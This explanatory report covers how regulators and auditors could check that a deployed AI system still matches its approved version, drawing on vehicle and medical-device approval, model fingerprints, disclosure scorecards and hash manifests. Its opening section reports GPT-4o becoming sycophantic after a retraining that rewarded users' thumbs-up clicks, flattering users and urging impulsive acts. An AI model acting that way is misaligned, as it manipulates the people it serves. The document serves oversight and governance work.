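# Checking that a deployed AI system still matches the version that was approved

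## What it means for a deployed system to match the approved one

A regulator, an auditor or the developer's own safety team approves an AI system after testing one particular version and reading its documentation. Most large AI systems, however, run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can later replace any part without changing the product's name. Somebody then has to check whether the system in service is still the version that was approved. Regulators have done this for vehicles and medical devices for decades, but much of the law for AI systems does not yet apply, and the methods for checking them are new.

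An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows the difficulty. The chatbot then ran on the model GPT-4o and had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began replacing the model with a retrained version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the retraining combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new model praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

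Users could see the behaviour but could not tie it to a named version, because the model was still called GPT-4o, as it had been through five major updates since May 2024. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and made no announcement, and it later conceded that its release notes contained too little information. In OpenAI's own checks before launch, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

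On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports a message from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that paying users would follow later on 29 April. For some hours, then, the same name referred to two models, and users got one or the other depending on whether they paid. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) adds that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. The detailed timeline comes from OpenAI, which published it afterwards.

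Outsiders know less about Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI and offered on the social network X. From 31 December 2025, many people asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

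X first restricted Grok's image generation on 8 January. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* reports that X limited image generation to subscribers, then blocked everyone from editing real people into revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced new restrictions on 14 January. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Because of these changes, anyone who queried Grok at that point was querying a different system from the one that had made the images.

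Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the outputs and which version xAI replaced it with. OpenAI could identify the update responsible. With Grok, an outsider cannot tell whether the cause was new weights, a loosened filter or a new feature, or whether the system had stayed the same and users had discovered what it would do.

### The layers of a deployed system

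A chatbot's name refers to a stack of parts, most of which a developer can change separately. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes into three layers.

The bottom layer is the model layer, which consists of the weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Developers can change the weights through further training, substitute a smaller model trained to imitate the original (distillation), or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time (quantization).

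The system layer surrounds the weights. It includes:

- the system prompt;
- filters that block certain requests or answers;
- retrieval sources, from which the system fetches documents while it answers;
- tools, such as a web browser, that the model can operate;
- routing rules, which pick the model that handles a given request;
- inference settings, such as the amount of computation allowed for each answer.

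The top layer is the product or interface through which people use the model. A model with the same name may behave differently in a chatbot than through the programming interface that businesses use, and a service may switch models mid-conversation.

All three changed around the April weekend. OpenAI had changed the weights by Friday and changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and by Tuesday the user's subscription determined which model answered. Ristea and Mavroudis would add the hardware and the serving software to the stack. They also stress that a hosted service assembles its configuration anew for each request, so two people who request the same model name at the same moment may reach different systems.

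A deployed system can stop matching the approved one without any secrecy. The name *deepseek-chat* has been continuously available since May 2024, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved it from one model to the next and recorded at least one upgrade in its public changelog. The term *silent update* covers only changes that alter a deployed system's behavior and that the developer has not publicly tied to a named version and date. The April update to GPT-4o was initially a silent update.

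Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance frameworks focus mostly on the model layer, although many changes happen above it. Those changes can affect whether a system is legal. For example, since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited marketing an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards listed in the preamble include refusal training, which changes the weights, as well as prompt guardrails and content filters, which do not. Two image generators can therefore have identical weights, yet only one may be legal to market because it has a working filter. An approval that covered only the weights would miss this difference. The deployed system should be compared with the whole *approved configuration*: the weights, system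 prompt, filters, retrieval sources, tools, routing, numerical precision and inference settings, as they stood when the system was approved.

### Same artefact, same behaviour, authorised change

Asking whether a deployed system matches the approved one can mean asking three different things: whether it is the same artefact, whether it behaves the same way, and whether someone with the authority to approve any changes did so.

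Ristea and Mavroudis state the question about the artefact precisely. Let $i$ be a public name and $c$ the context in which somebody uses it (the time, region and account type). The service maps the two to a configuration, $r(i;c) = s$. The name is stable over a set of contexts $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same for every $c$ in $C$. The name "GPT-4o" was not stable across users on 29 April. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim attached to an unstable name *unbound*, because it may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can later recover which system that was.

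One weakness of the definition is that a name fails only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and judging what is material requires some view about behaviour. An approval authority (the public body, or the body it designates, that grants and withdraws approvals) can avoid this problem by listing in advance which components count.

Testing can show whether a deployed system behaves like the approved one, but only in the situations the test's designers thought to include. Whether the system is still authorised depends on the rules in force, and some rules allow considerable change. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer may describe in advance how a system that keeps learning will change, and those changes do not require a new assessment.

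Whether a deployed system matches the approved one can depend on whether an inspector compares artefact, behaviour or authorisation. Suppose an authority had approved GPT-4o as it stood on Wednesday 23 April, and an inspector checked it early on Monday 28 April, before the rollback. The artefact was different, since both the weights and the system prompt had changed. A test of mathematics or coding might well have shown nothing wrong with its behaviour, while a test for flattery would probably have revealed the problem, even with Sunday's patch in place. OpenAI's staff had approved the launch through their normal process, but the imagined authority had not approved the changed system. By Wednesday 30 April, the old weights and the old behaviour were back. But OpenAI did not state whether it had also withdrawn Sunday's change to the system prompt, so a strict inspector still could not have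 confirmed that the artefact matched.

In some respects, the question about the artefact comes before the other two. An inspector who does not know about a change cannot ask whether anyone permitted it, and similar answers on a set of test questions do not prove that nothing changed. It is also the hardest of the three for outsiders to answer. None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one described in its safety documents.

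### How vehicles and medical devices get approval

Countries differ on who decides, before a vehicle is sold, whether it meets the rules. The EU, Japan and many other countries use *type approval*. A technical service tests a representative vehicle or part, the approval authority approves the type, and the approval covers every unit that the maker builds to the same design. *Conformity of production* checks then establish whether new units still match the type, and *in-service conformity* tests check the exhaust emissions of cars already on the road. The United States has no such approval for vehicle safety. The maker itself certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. For emissions, however, the Environmental Protection Agency must issue a certificate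 before sale. A European inspector can therefore compare a car with an approved type, but an American safety inspector can compare it only with the standards.

The United States, unlike the EU, has a central gatekeeper for medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA *clears* most moderate-risk devices once the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. It *approves* the riskiest devices, for which the maker must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Many low-risk devices need neither. In the EU, the maker declares that its device conforms to the law, but all except the lowest-risk devices first need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products and audit their makers. The notified body examines the technical file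 and the maker's quality management system (its procedures for design, changes and complaints), and it returns for regular audits. European certification is therefore partly a judgement on how the company handles change, so it is closer than the FDA's process to what the AI Act sets up.

### Which AI systems need approval in December 2026

At present, an AI system needs approval where existing product law requires it. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device goes to the FDA in the United States and, in most cases, to a notified body in the EU. A driver-assistance system needs type approval in countries that use it, while in the United States the manufacturer certifies the vehicle. The assessments required by the AI Act itself have not started.

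The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than a week earlier, an amending law took effect and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. Cars fall largely outside this scheme, as machinery has since the amendment. Their own product laws are to incorporate the AI requirements.

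| AI system | Who assesses it before release | From |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device software | FDA in the US; in the EU a notified body, except for the lowest risks | Now |
| Driving systems in vehicles | Approval authority under type approval; the maker in the US | Now |
| Biometric systems under Annex III | The developer or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
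| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models and chatbots | No outside body | No date set |

Even when the rules apply, outside approval will be the exception for Annex III systems. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page with the Act's provision on assessment, sets out *internal control* for seven of the annex's eight areas, meaning that the developer checks its own system without a notified body. Only the eighth area, biometrics, may require a notified body. It covers remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition. A developer of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has fully applied the official European standards, or common specifications that the Commission may issue in their place. If neither exists when the rules apply, the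 developer must use a notified body. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of the assessment and passes the work to a notified body.

No part of this scheme requires approval for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. In April 2025, GPT-4o needed only OpenAI's own approval. Developers still have legal duties. Those who make general-purpose models have had documentation duties in the EU since August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to assess serious risks and disclose substantial modifications. Neither law requires an authority's consent before release. Beyond such laws, the only other measures are voluntary ones, namely company safety policies and codes of practice that developers can choose whether to sign.

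The postponement has also made whether a system has changed a separate legal question. A high-risk system already in service when the new rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union wrote this exemption in terms of units of a "type and model", which fits manufactured products such as lifts better than a service that its developer retrains every month. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 will have a strong incentive to call each later retraining minor. An authority that disagrees will have to show what the design was on the day before the rules took effect.

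## Recording exactly what was approved

An inspector can compare a running system with the approved one only if somebody recorded what the approved one contained. Vehicle regulators have detailed rules for this, because carmakers now send new software to cars they sold years ago. The rules tie each approval to a label, and each label to a list of software.

### Software identifiers in vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to vehicles. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes it, and many countries that use type approval apply it. The original version, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), took effect in January 2021 and defines the RXSWIN, an identifier for the software relevant to a particular approval. The vehicle maker chooses the identifier, and the X stands for the number of the UN regulation that covers the system. For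 example, Regulation No. 79 covers steering, so approved steering software has an R79SWIN. A car with separate approvals for brakes, steering and automated lane keeping can have an identifier for each.

For every RXSWIN, the maker keeps an auditable register of all the relevant software before and after each update, with version numbers and *integrity validation data*. UNECE defines this data as a representation of digital data that can be used in comparisons to detect errors or changes, such as a checksum or hash. The regulation accepts either. A checksum catches accidental damage, but somebody who wants to alter a file can often do so without changing its checksum. A cryptographic hash makes that far harder.

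To check whether a car has its approved steering software, an inspector plugs a reader into the on-board diagnostic port, the socket that garages use to read fault codes, and reads the R79SWIN. If that number matches the approval documents, the register shows which software versions and hashes belong to it. The maker can then check the software on the steering unit against that list. Regulation No. 156 requires the maker to have a process for this check, and another for giving the register to authorities that need it for production checks, recalls or periodic inspections.

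The inspector can read the port without the maker's help but depends on the maker for everything else, because the port has to supply only an identifier or a version number. The maker must protect the identifier from unauthorised changes and explain the protection to the approval authority in confidence, but this does not guard against the maker's own mistakes. If a faulty update replaced the steering software but left the old R79SWIN in place, the reading would still look right.

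Even when everything works, software can change while its RXSWIN stays the same. The maker has to change the RXSWIN only if a modification leads to a new approval or an extension of the old one. After a small fix that leads to neither, the register shows new versions and hashes under the same RXSWIN. An authority for AI systems would need both a label like the RXSWIN and a list of hashes, because it could not tell from the label alone whether the artefact had changed, or from the hashes alone whether anyone had authorised the change.

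The maker must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the configuration before and after, and whether the maker applied for approval. The authority keeps the formal approval documents and the maker keeps its supporting material for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, so an inspector can still find out what the authority approved.

### The 2026 disputes over the RXSWIN

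The RXSWIN was optional in the original regulation. In November 2025 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a revised version, the 01 series of amendments, by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's papers. The revision makes the RXSWIN mandatory where it applies, and governments and carmakers spent much of 2026 arguing over where and how it should apply.

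One dispute is over whether to add software identifiers to other UN regulations. Regulation No. 156 calls for an identifier, the RXSWIN, for steering software, but it can appear on the approval form only if the steering regulation also provides for it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification to thirteen regulations. Approval forms would then record the RXSWIN and whether the vehicle stores it. Manufacturers could also get separate approval for the software in cars already on the road, so that it need not match the software in new ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that in February OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted that adding these provisions to every regulation was worthwhile and warned of circular references. In September OICA and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, asked the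 working group to drop a link to the 01 series from two regulations on automated driving and driver assistance. The group settled several points on 3 September but not the wording for automated lane keeping. Later that month its parent committee sent the amended text on to its next session without adopting it.

A second dispute is about cars that do not store their RXSWIN. The diagnostic port on such a car gives only software versions, so someone has to work out which RXSWIN they belong to. Without that link, an inspector could have an accurate version number and still not know whether an approval covers it. In September Japan proposed that makers declare the link and stop declaring every new version to the authority. Its 20 November proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, keeps those declarations and adds the link.

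Japan also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the maker's register, since the access details seem to go only to the granting authority. Countries that apply a UN regulation accept one another's approvals, so an inspector may well be checking a car approved abroad. The same problem would arise sooner with approvals of AI services, because one hosted system can serve users in dozens of countries on the day of its release.

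### Device identifiers for medical software

Medical device law also requires software to carry a unique device identifier (UDI). The UDI combines a *device identifier*, which gives the maker and model, with a *production identifier*, which gives the batch or serial number of a physical device or the version of a software product. The FDA requires standalone software to show its UDI in plain text when it starts or through a menu command such as "About". The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule, and it requires software without a screen to be able to transmit the UDI through a programming interface. A hosted AI model could likewise send an identifier with every answer.

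The EU regulation also specifies which part must change. A modification requires a new device identifier if it alters the software's original performance, its safety, its intended use or the way it interprets data, and the regulation's examples include new or modified algorithms. Bug fixes, security patches and other minor revisions require only a new production identifier. This has an advantage over the RXSWIN because a nurse can see from the "About" screen that a minor revision has taken place. The RXSWIN can stay the same after a minor revision, and then only people with access to the register can find out about it. The American rule requires a new device identifier for a new "version or model", but it lets the maker set the limits within which devices count as the same version or model.

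Neither rule requires a hash. The software displays its own UDI, but the maker assigns that identifier, so the display would stay the same if the maker replaced a component and forgot to raise the version number. The FDA's public database does not solve this, because it lists device identifiers without the production identifiers that distinguish minor versions. The risk of forgetting is small for a product that changes twice a year under an audited quality system, but much larger for a hosted assistant if different teams can change its prompt, filters and routing on the same afternoon.

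### Names for hosted AI models

An approval needs a name that refers to the same configuration in every context where people rely on it. Ristea and Mavroudis call this *referential stability* and write it $\text{stable}(r,i,C)$, which means that the name $i$ refers to the same configuration, $r(i;c)$, in every context $c$ in $C$. A safety claim is also unbound if the name no longer refers to any configuration, as when a model has been retired.

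Stability depends on the context as well as the name. An authority that approves an assistant for one hospital for one year needs the name to be stable only for that hospital's requests during that year, even if the developer serves something else in another country. It also depends on how finely someone distinguishes configurations. An R79SWIN is stable if any two sets of software under the same approval count as one configuration, but not if every changed file makes a new one.

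Ristea and Mavroudis compare several kinds of name in Git, which most software teams use to track versions of their code. Git computes a commit's hash from its content, so a hash always refers to the same content. A tag such as "release 2.0" stays on one commit by convention, but someone can move it. A branch name is designed to move to newer code.

AI developers give their models names that work like tags and branches in version control. A snapshot such as *gpt-4o-2024-08-06* is supposed to denote one fixed version, while the alias *gpt-4o* can be moved to a newer snapshot. Customers have to trust that a snapshot doesn't change, though one of OpenAI's interfaces also returns a code called *system_fingerprint* with each answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the configuration of the servers that handled the request, and developers should treat a new code as a sign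 that something has changed.

To test whether the code could serve as a stable reference, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They queried six model names: two aliases and four snapshots. In each round they sent the same prompt 100 times to one name from one American account, with a fixed random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Only the time varied on their side, so any variation in the fingerprints had to come from OpenAI.

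| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints in 11,600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

The fingerprint can reflect the serving software and hardware as well as the weights, so 37 fingerprints for OpenAI's May 2024 snapshot do not show that OpenAI ran 37 different models under that name. A large service spreads its requests over many machines, and if their setups differ, two identical requests can return different fingerprints even though the weights are the same. OpenAI does not publish exactly what changes the fingerprint, so an outsider cannot tell from a new one whether the model or the server changed.

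The fingerprints do carry some information, however. The alias *gpt-4o*, which pointed to the August 2024 snapshot according to OpenAI's documentation, shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with that snapshot. The May and November snapshots shared none with any other name. Someone who collected thousands of fingerprints might therefore notice if an alias moved to another snapshot, but a single unfamiliar fingerprint is very weak evidence of a change.

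Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated snapshots do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. They may be right, but they define a model name as unstable only if its configurations differ materially, and their study compared fingerprint codes, not the content of the answers. Their results do clearly show that an approval authority cannot use this fingerprint to identify what it approved. The fingerprint will soon be unavailable anyway, since OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

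### What developers and hosts disclose about versions

The fingerprint study covers one developer, while Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard rates nine developers and seven hosts on what an outsider can learn about versions and changes. It scores developers on 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total, covering topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety evaluations and the models in service. It scores hosts on four separate questions.

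One rater scored everything using public documents and ordinary access to the programming interfaces, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. Where documentation had changed, the rater consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. For every question on which all the developers scored zero, the rater searched specifically for a counterexample. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed. The all-zero results are probably more reliable than the totals, because a single counterexample would have disproved any one of them and the search found none.

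The developers averaged 16.4 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Meta restricted access to its interface during part of the study, which limited what the rater could confirm. The answers on versions and evaluations are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
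| Documents a snapshot that customers can hold on to | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders trace an answer to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed results for *gpt-5-thinking* and *gpt-5-main*, but it does not state which snapshot produced which result. Customers request dated snapshots such as *gpt-5-2025-08-07*, so they cannot tell from the report which results apply to the snapshot they use. Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name that customers can request. But some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards,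 so they do not all describe the released model. Customers who request the fixed name also have only Anthropic's word that they are getting the same weights, system prompt and filters.

Vehicle regulators have noticed a similar gap in their own records. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) describes a proposal that test reports identify the specific software on the tested vehicle. Any AI developer could similarly identify the version it tested by adding one line to its safety report.

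Aliases are a larger problem, because developers deliberately change the model behind them. DeepSeek's alias *deepseek-chat* went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An approval of "deepseek-chat" would have covered models that the authority had never seen, though the authority could at least have followed the changes in DeepSeek's release notes. Changes to consumer chatbots are harder to follow, because none of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using.

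The same weights can also behave differently depending on which company hosts them. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, and Abraham and Bucknall found no other host that does. Anyone comparing the open model *gpt-oss-120b* on Together AI and Groq therefore knows the precision only for Together AI.

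Of the hosts, Replicate comes closest to providing a usable record. It identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available under their own hashes, so an evaluator who notes the hash can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed references are practical in a commercial service. They are right about the record-keeping, but the hash alone does not show which files produced a given answer. Replicate both assigns the hash and runs the model, so the customer still relies on it to load the matching version. Replicate also scored three out of four, the same as five hosts without content hashes, so the total scores do not reflect the difference that matters most here.

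A zero on the Scorecard means the rater found no public evidence. The developer may still have excellent internal records, and an authority with legal powers could demand them. The remaining difficulty is deciding what those records should contain.

### A manifest for a hospital triage assistant

Consider an invented example. A hospital uses an AI assistant that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests how urgently a nurse should see them. An authority approves it, and the developer supplies a *manifest*, a list of every component of the approved configuration with a hash for each. If $x_k$ is the file that holds component $k$ and $H$ is the hash function, the component's hash is $h_k = H(x_k)$. The developer then joins the eight hashes together in a fixed order and hashes the result, which gives one code for the whole configuration:

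$$R = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_8).$$

The approved system prompt includes the line "Send any patient with chest pain to the emergency team." Suppose somebody at the developer changes "chest pain" to "severe chest pain." In a separate case, somebody only adds a space at the end of the line. The table shows the manifests for the approved version and the two changed versions. The codes are made up and only eight characters long; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

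| Component | Approved | "Severe" added | Blank space added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab |
| System prompt | e4b2f671 | **19d8a03c** | **b75f26e9** |
| Filters | 52a7cc08 | 52a7cc08 | 52a7cc08 |
| Retrieval sources | d90f1b34 | d90f1b34 | d90f1b34 |
| Tools | 8836e5fa | 8836e5fa | 8836e5fa |
| Routing | 2bf4079d | 2bf4079d | 2bf4079d |
| Numerical precision | a1c65e72 | a1c65e72 | a1c65e72 |
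| Inference settings | 6e03d8b5 | 6e03d8b5 | 6e03d8b5 |
| **Whole configuration** | f3927ad4 | **08be61c7** | **c46d15f0** |

An inspector who compares only the last row can tell that something has changed, but not what. Comparing the other rows shows that the system prompt changed and the weights and filters did not, so the authority would not have to repeat tests that concern only the filter files, for example.

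The hashes don't show which edit is dangerous and which is harmless. With the word "severe" in the prompt, the assistant might send a patient to the waiting room during a heart attack because the patient has only a mild ache in the chest. The blank space will almost certainly make no difference. Both edits produce an entirely new hash, because a good hash function scrambles its output after any change, however small. For the same reason, counting the characters that differ between two hashes doesn't show how much an edit matters.

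To judge a change to the prompt, somebody has to read the old version next to the new one. Nobody can recover the text from a hash, so the authority should keep a copy of the approved prompt as well as its hash. It should also keep copies of the filter rules, routing rules and settings, which are usually small files. Weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes and are a developer's most valuable secret, so it makes more sense for the developer to store them, with a duty to preserve them. The ten-year rule in Regulation No. 156 is a possible model. Reading two sets of weights side by side would reveal little anyway, so the authority would have to test the model again to judge a change.

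The developer and the authority also have to agree on how to write the files before hashing them. If one program saves the settings in alphabetical order and another does not, the hashes will differ even though the settings are identical. Splitting the same weights across more files also changes the hashes. Inspectors who see such false alarms every week will start to ignore them. The manifest should therefore specify the file format and the hash function.

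A hash of a long, secret prompt reveals nothing about the prompt, but a hash of a short settings file may reveal the settings, since an outsider can hash every plausible combination until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each file before hashing it and giving the string only to the authority. Alternatively, it can publish the single hash for the whole configuration and share the component hashes only with inspectors.

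Retrieval sources and tools are the hardest to record exactly. If the assistant looks up the hospital's treatment guidelines, the retrieval hash changes whenever the hospital revises them, even though the developer did nothing. It is better to record the rule for choosing documents, which should stay fixed, separately from a dated hash of the collection, which may change. If the authority demanded a frozen copy instead, the assistant would give advice from outdated guidelines. A tool that another company runs, such as an online drug database, provides no file to hash. The manifest can record its address and version, but these are only names and can stay the same when the tool changes.

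A match covers only the listed components. This manifest omits the hardware and the serving software, so a new processor that rounds numbers differently could change some answers while all eight hashes still matched. An authority that cares about such differences has to add a ninth row, and the whole-configuration code will then change every time the developer replaces a server. Even a perfect match shows only that the developer presented the approved files. Confirming that those files are being used to answer patients takes further evidence, such as a signed statement from secure hardware.

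Hashing is practical even with frequent updates, because a developer can automatically generate a manifest for every release and add it to a register like the one carmakers keep. Carmakers must also determine whether each update affects the approval before they can decide whether the RXSWIN stays the same, and this is harder to automate. A developer that updates daily would have to make that judgment every day, and the hashes would help only by showing which files to read.

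## Deciding which updates need a new approval

Authorities cannot review every update to an approved product, so the law has to define which updates need a new approval. The company behind an update usually decides whether it needs one, and the authority can check that decision afterwards. The legal tests for cars, medical devices and AI systems use different criteria, so the same update can need a new approval under one test but not under another.

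### The vehicle test

Carmakers have to assess every software update for its effect on their approvals. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the maker must consider whether:

- entries in the *information package*, the file of descriptions and test reports behind the approval, will need to change;
- the test results no longer cover the vehicle;
- changes to the vehicle's functions will affect its approval.

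Suppose an authority has approved a lane-keeping system for speeds up to 60 km/h. Raising the limit to 130 km/h would change an entry in the package. Making the car brake later might not change any entry, but the stopping distances from the approval tests would no longer be accurate for the car. Adding automatic lane changes would give the car a function that nobody had tested.

The assessment also covers functions that an update merely switches on. Some cars leave the factory with features installed but disabled, so a one-line settings change can add a function. AI developers can do the same, for example by turning on a web browser they had already connected to a chatbot.

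The maker applies the test itself, but it must record whether each update affects any parameter of an approval, and confirm in the same record that the update passed verification and validation. An inspector can therefore review the updates that the maker judged not to affect an approval and dispute individual decisions.

*General provisions on amendments of EU type-approvals* (2020), an article of the EU's car approval law, requires the maker to report any change to the information package without delay. The authority then decides whether the change calls for a revision, an extension or a new approval. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a *revision* is for changes after which the vehicle still complies and no test needs repeating. The authority reissues the affected pages, marked with the date and nature of the change.

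An *extension* widens the existing approval to cover the changed vehicle. *Amendments to EU type-approvals*, from the parallel law on two- and three-wheeled vehicles, provides for an extension if the change calls for further tests, if it alters the certificate, or if new legal requirements have come into force. A *new approval* is needed when a change takes the vehicle outside the approved type. Each UN regulation lists the features that vehicles of one type must share, so whether a change needs a new approval depends on that list.

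The original UN (2021) text of Regulation No. 156 similarly lets the authority either accept that a changed vehicle still fits the earlier approval or require a further test report.

Carmakers also update cars they no longer build. The proposal on software identifiers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would let them keep extending the approval for such cars by not counting production as permanently ended. A hosted AI service has no production line, so its approval would need a similar rule from the start.

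For an AI system, the vehicle test depends heavily on how detailed the information package is. If the package included the triage assistant's whole manifest, the developer would have to report even a blank space added to the prompt. If the package recorded only that the assistant "follows a safety prompt", the developer could change "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" without altering any entry. Recording each component exactly, and listing beside it the kinds of change that need a report, can avoid both problems.

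### The FDA's test and the PCCP

In the United States, the maker of a medical device decides whether a change requires a new submission to the FDA. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker must generally file one if the change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker usually needs a new clearance for a cleared device and a supplement to the existing approval for an approved one.

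The word "could" means the maker has to judge an update by what might go wrong. If the maker decides not to file a submission, it documents its reasons. Under separate FDA guidance on software changes, makers can release a patch without a submission if its only effect is to strengthen cybersecurity. Releasing a retrained model without a submission is much harder to justify, because retraining is normally meant to change how the device performs.

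If every update needed a new approval, a company that retrained its model every few months would spend much of its time on paperwork. The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019 to reduce this burden, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A PCCP has three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the maker expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the changes, and whether all devices will get the same version. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes might include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a subgroup of patients, but they must keep the device within its intended use.

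The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers how to collect new data, separate training data from test data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks, and release the update to users. If an update fails its tests and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and hold the update back.

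The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unmodified device. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why this is necessary, because its changes caused harm in combination.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and cites the plan's title and version number in the authorisation letter. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without seeking a new authorisation. A change that is not in the plan goes through the ordinary test. A maker that carries out a listed change but departs from the protocol will probably need a new submission, and releasing the update without one can lead to seizure of the device or a court injunction. Amending the plan generally requires a submission too. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor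 technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the FDA's August 2025 guidance, which has the same three parts. According to the paper, a PCCP does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developer also compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients, to confirm that the new version's were not unacceptably worse.

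### How many devices have a PCCP

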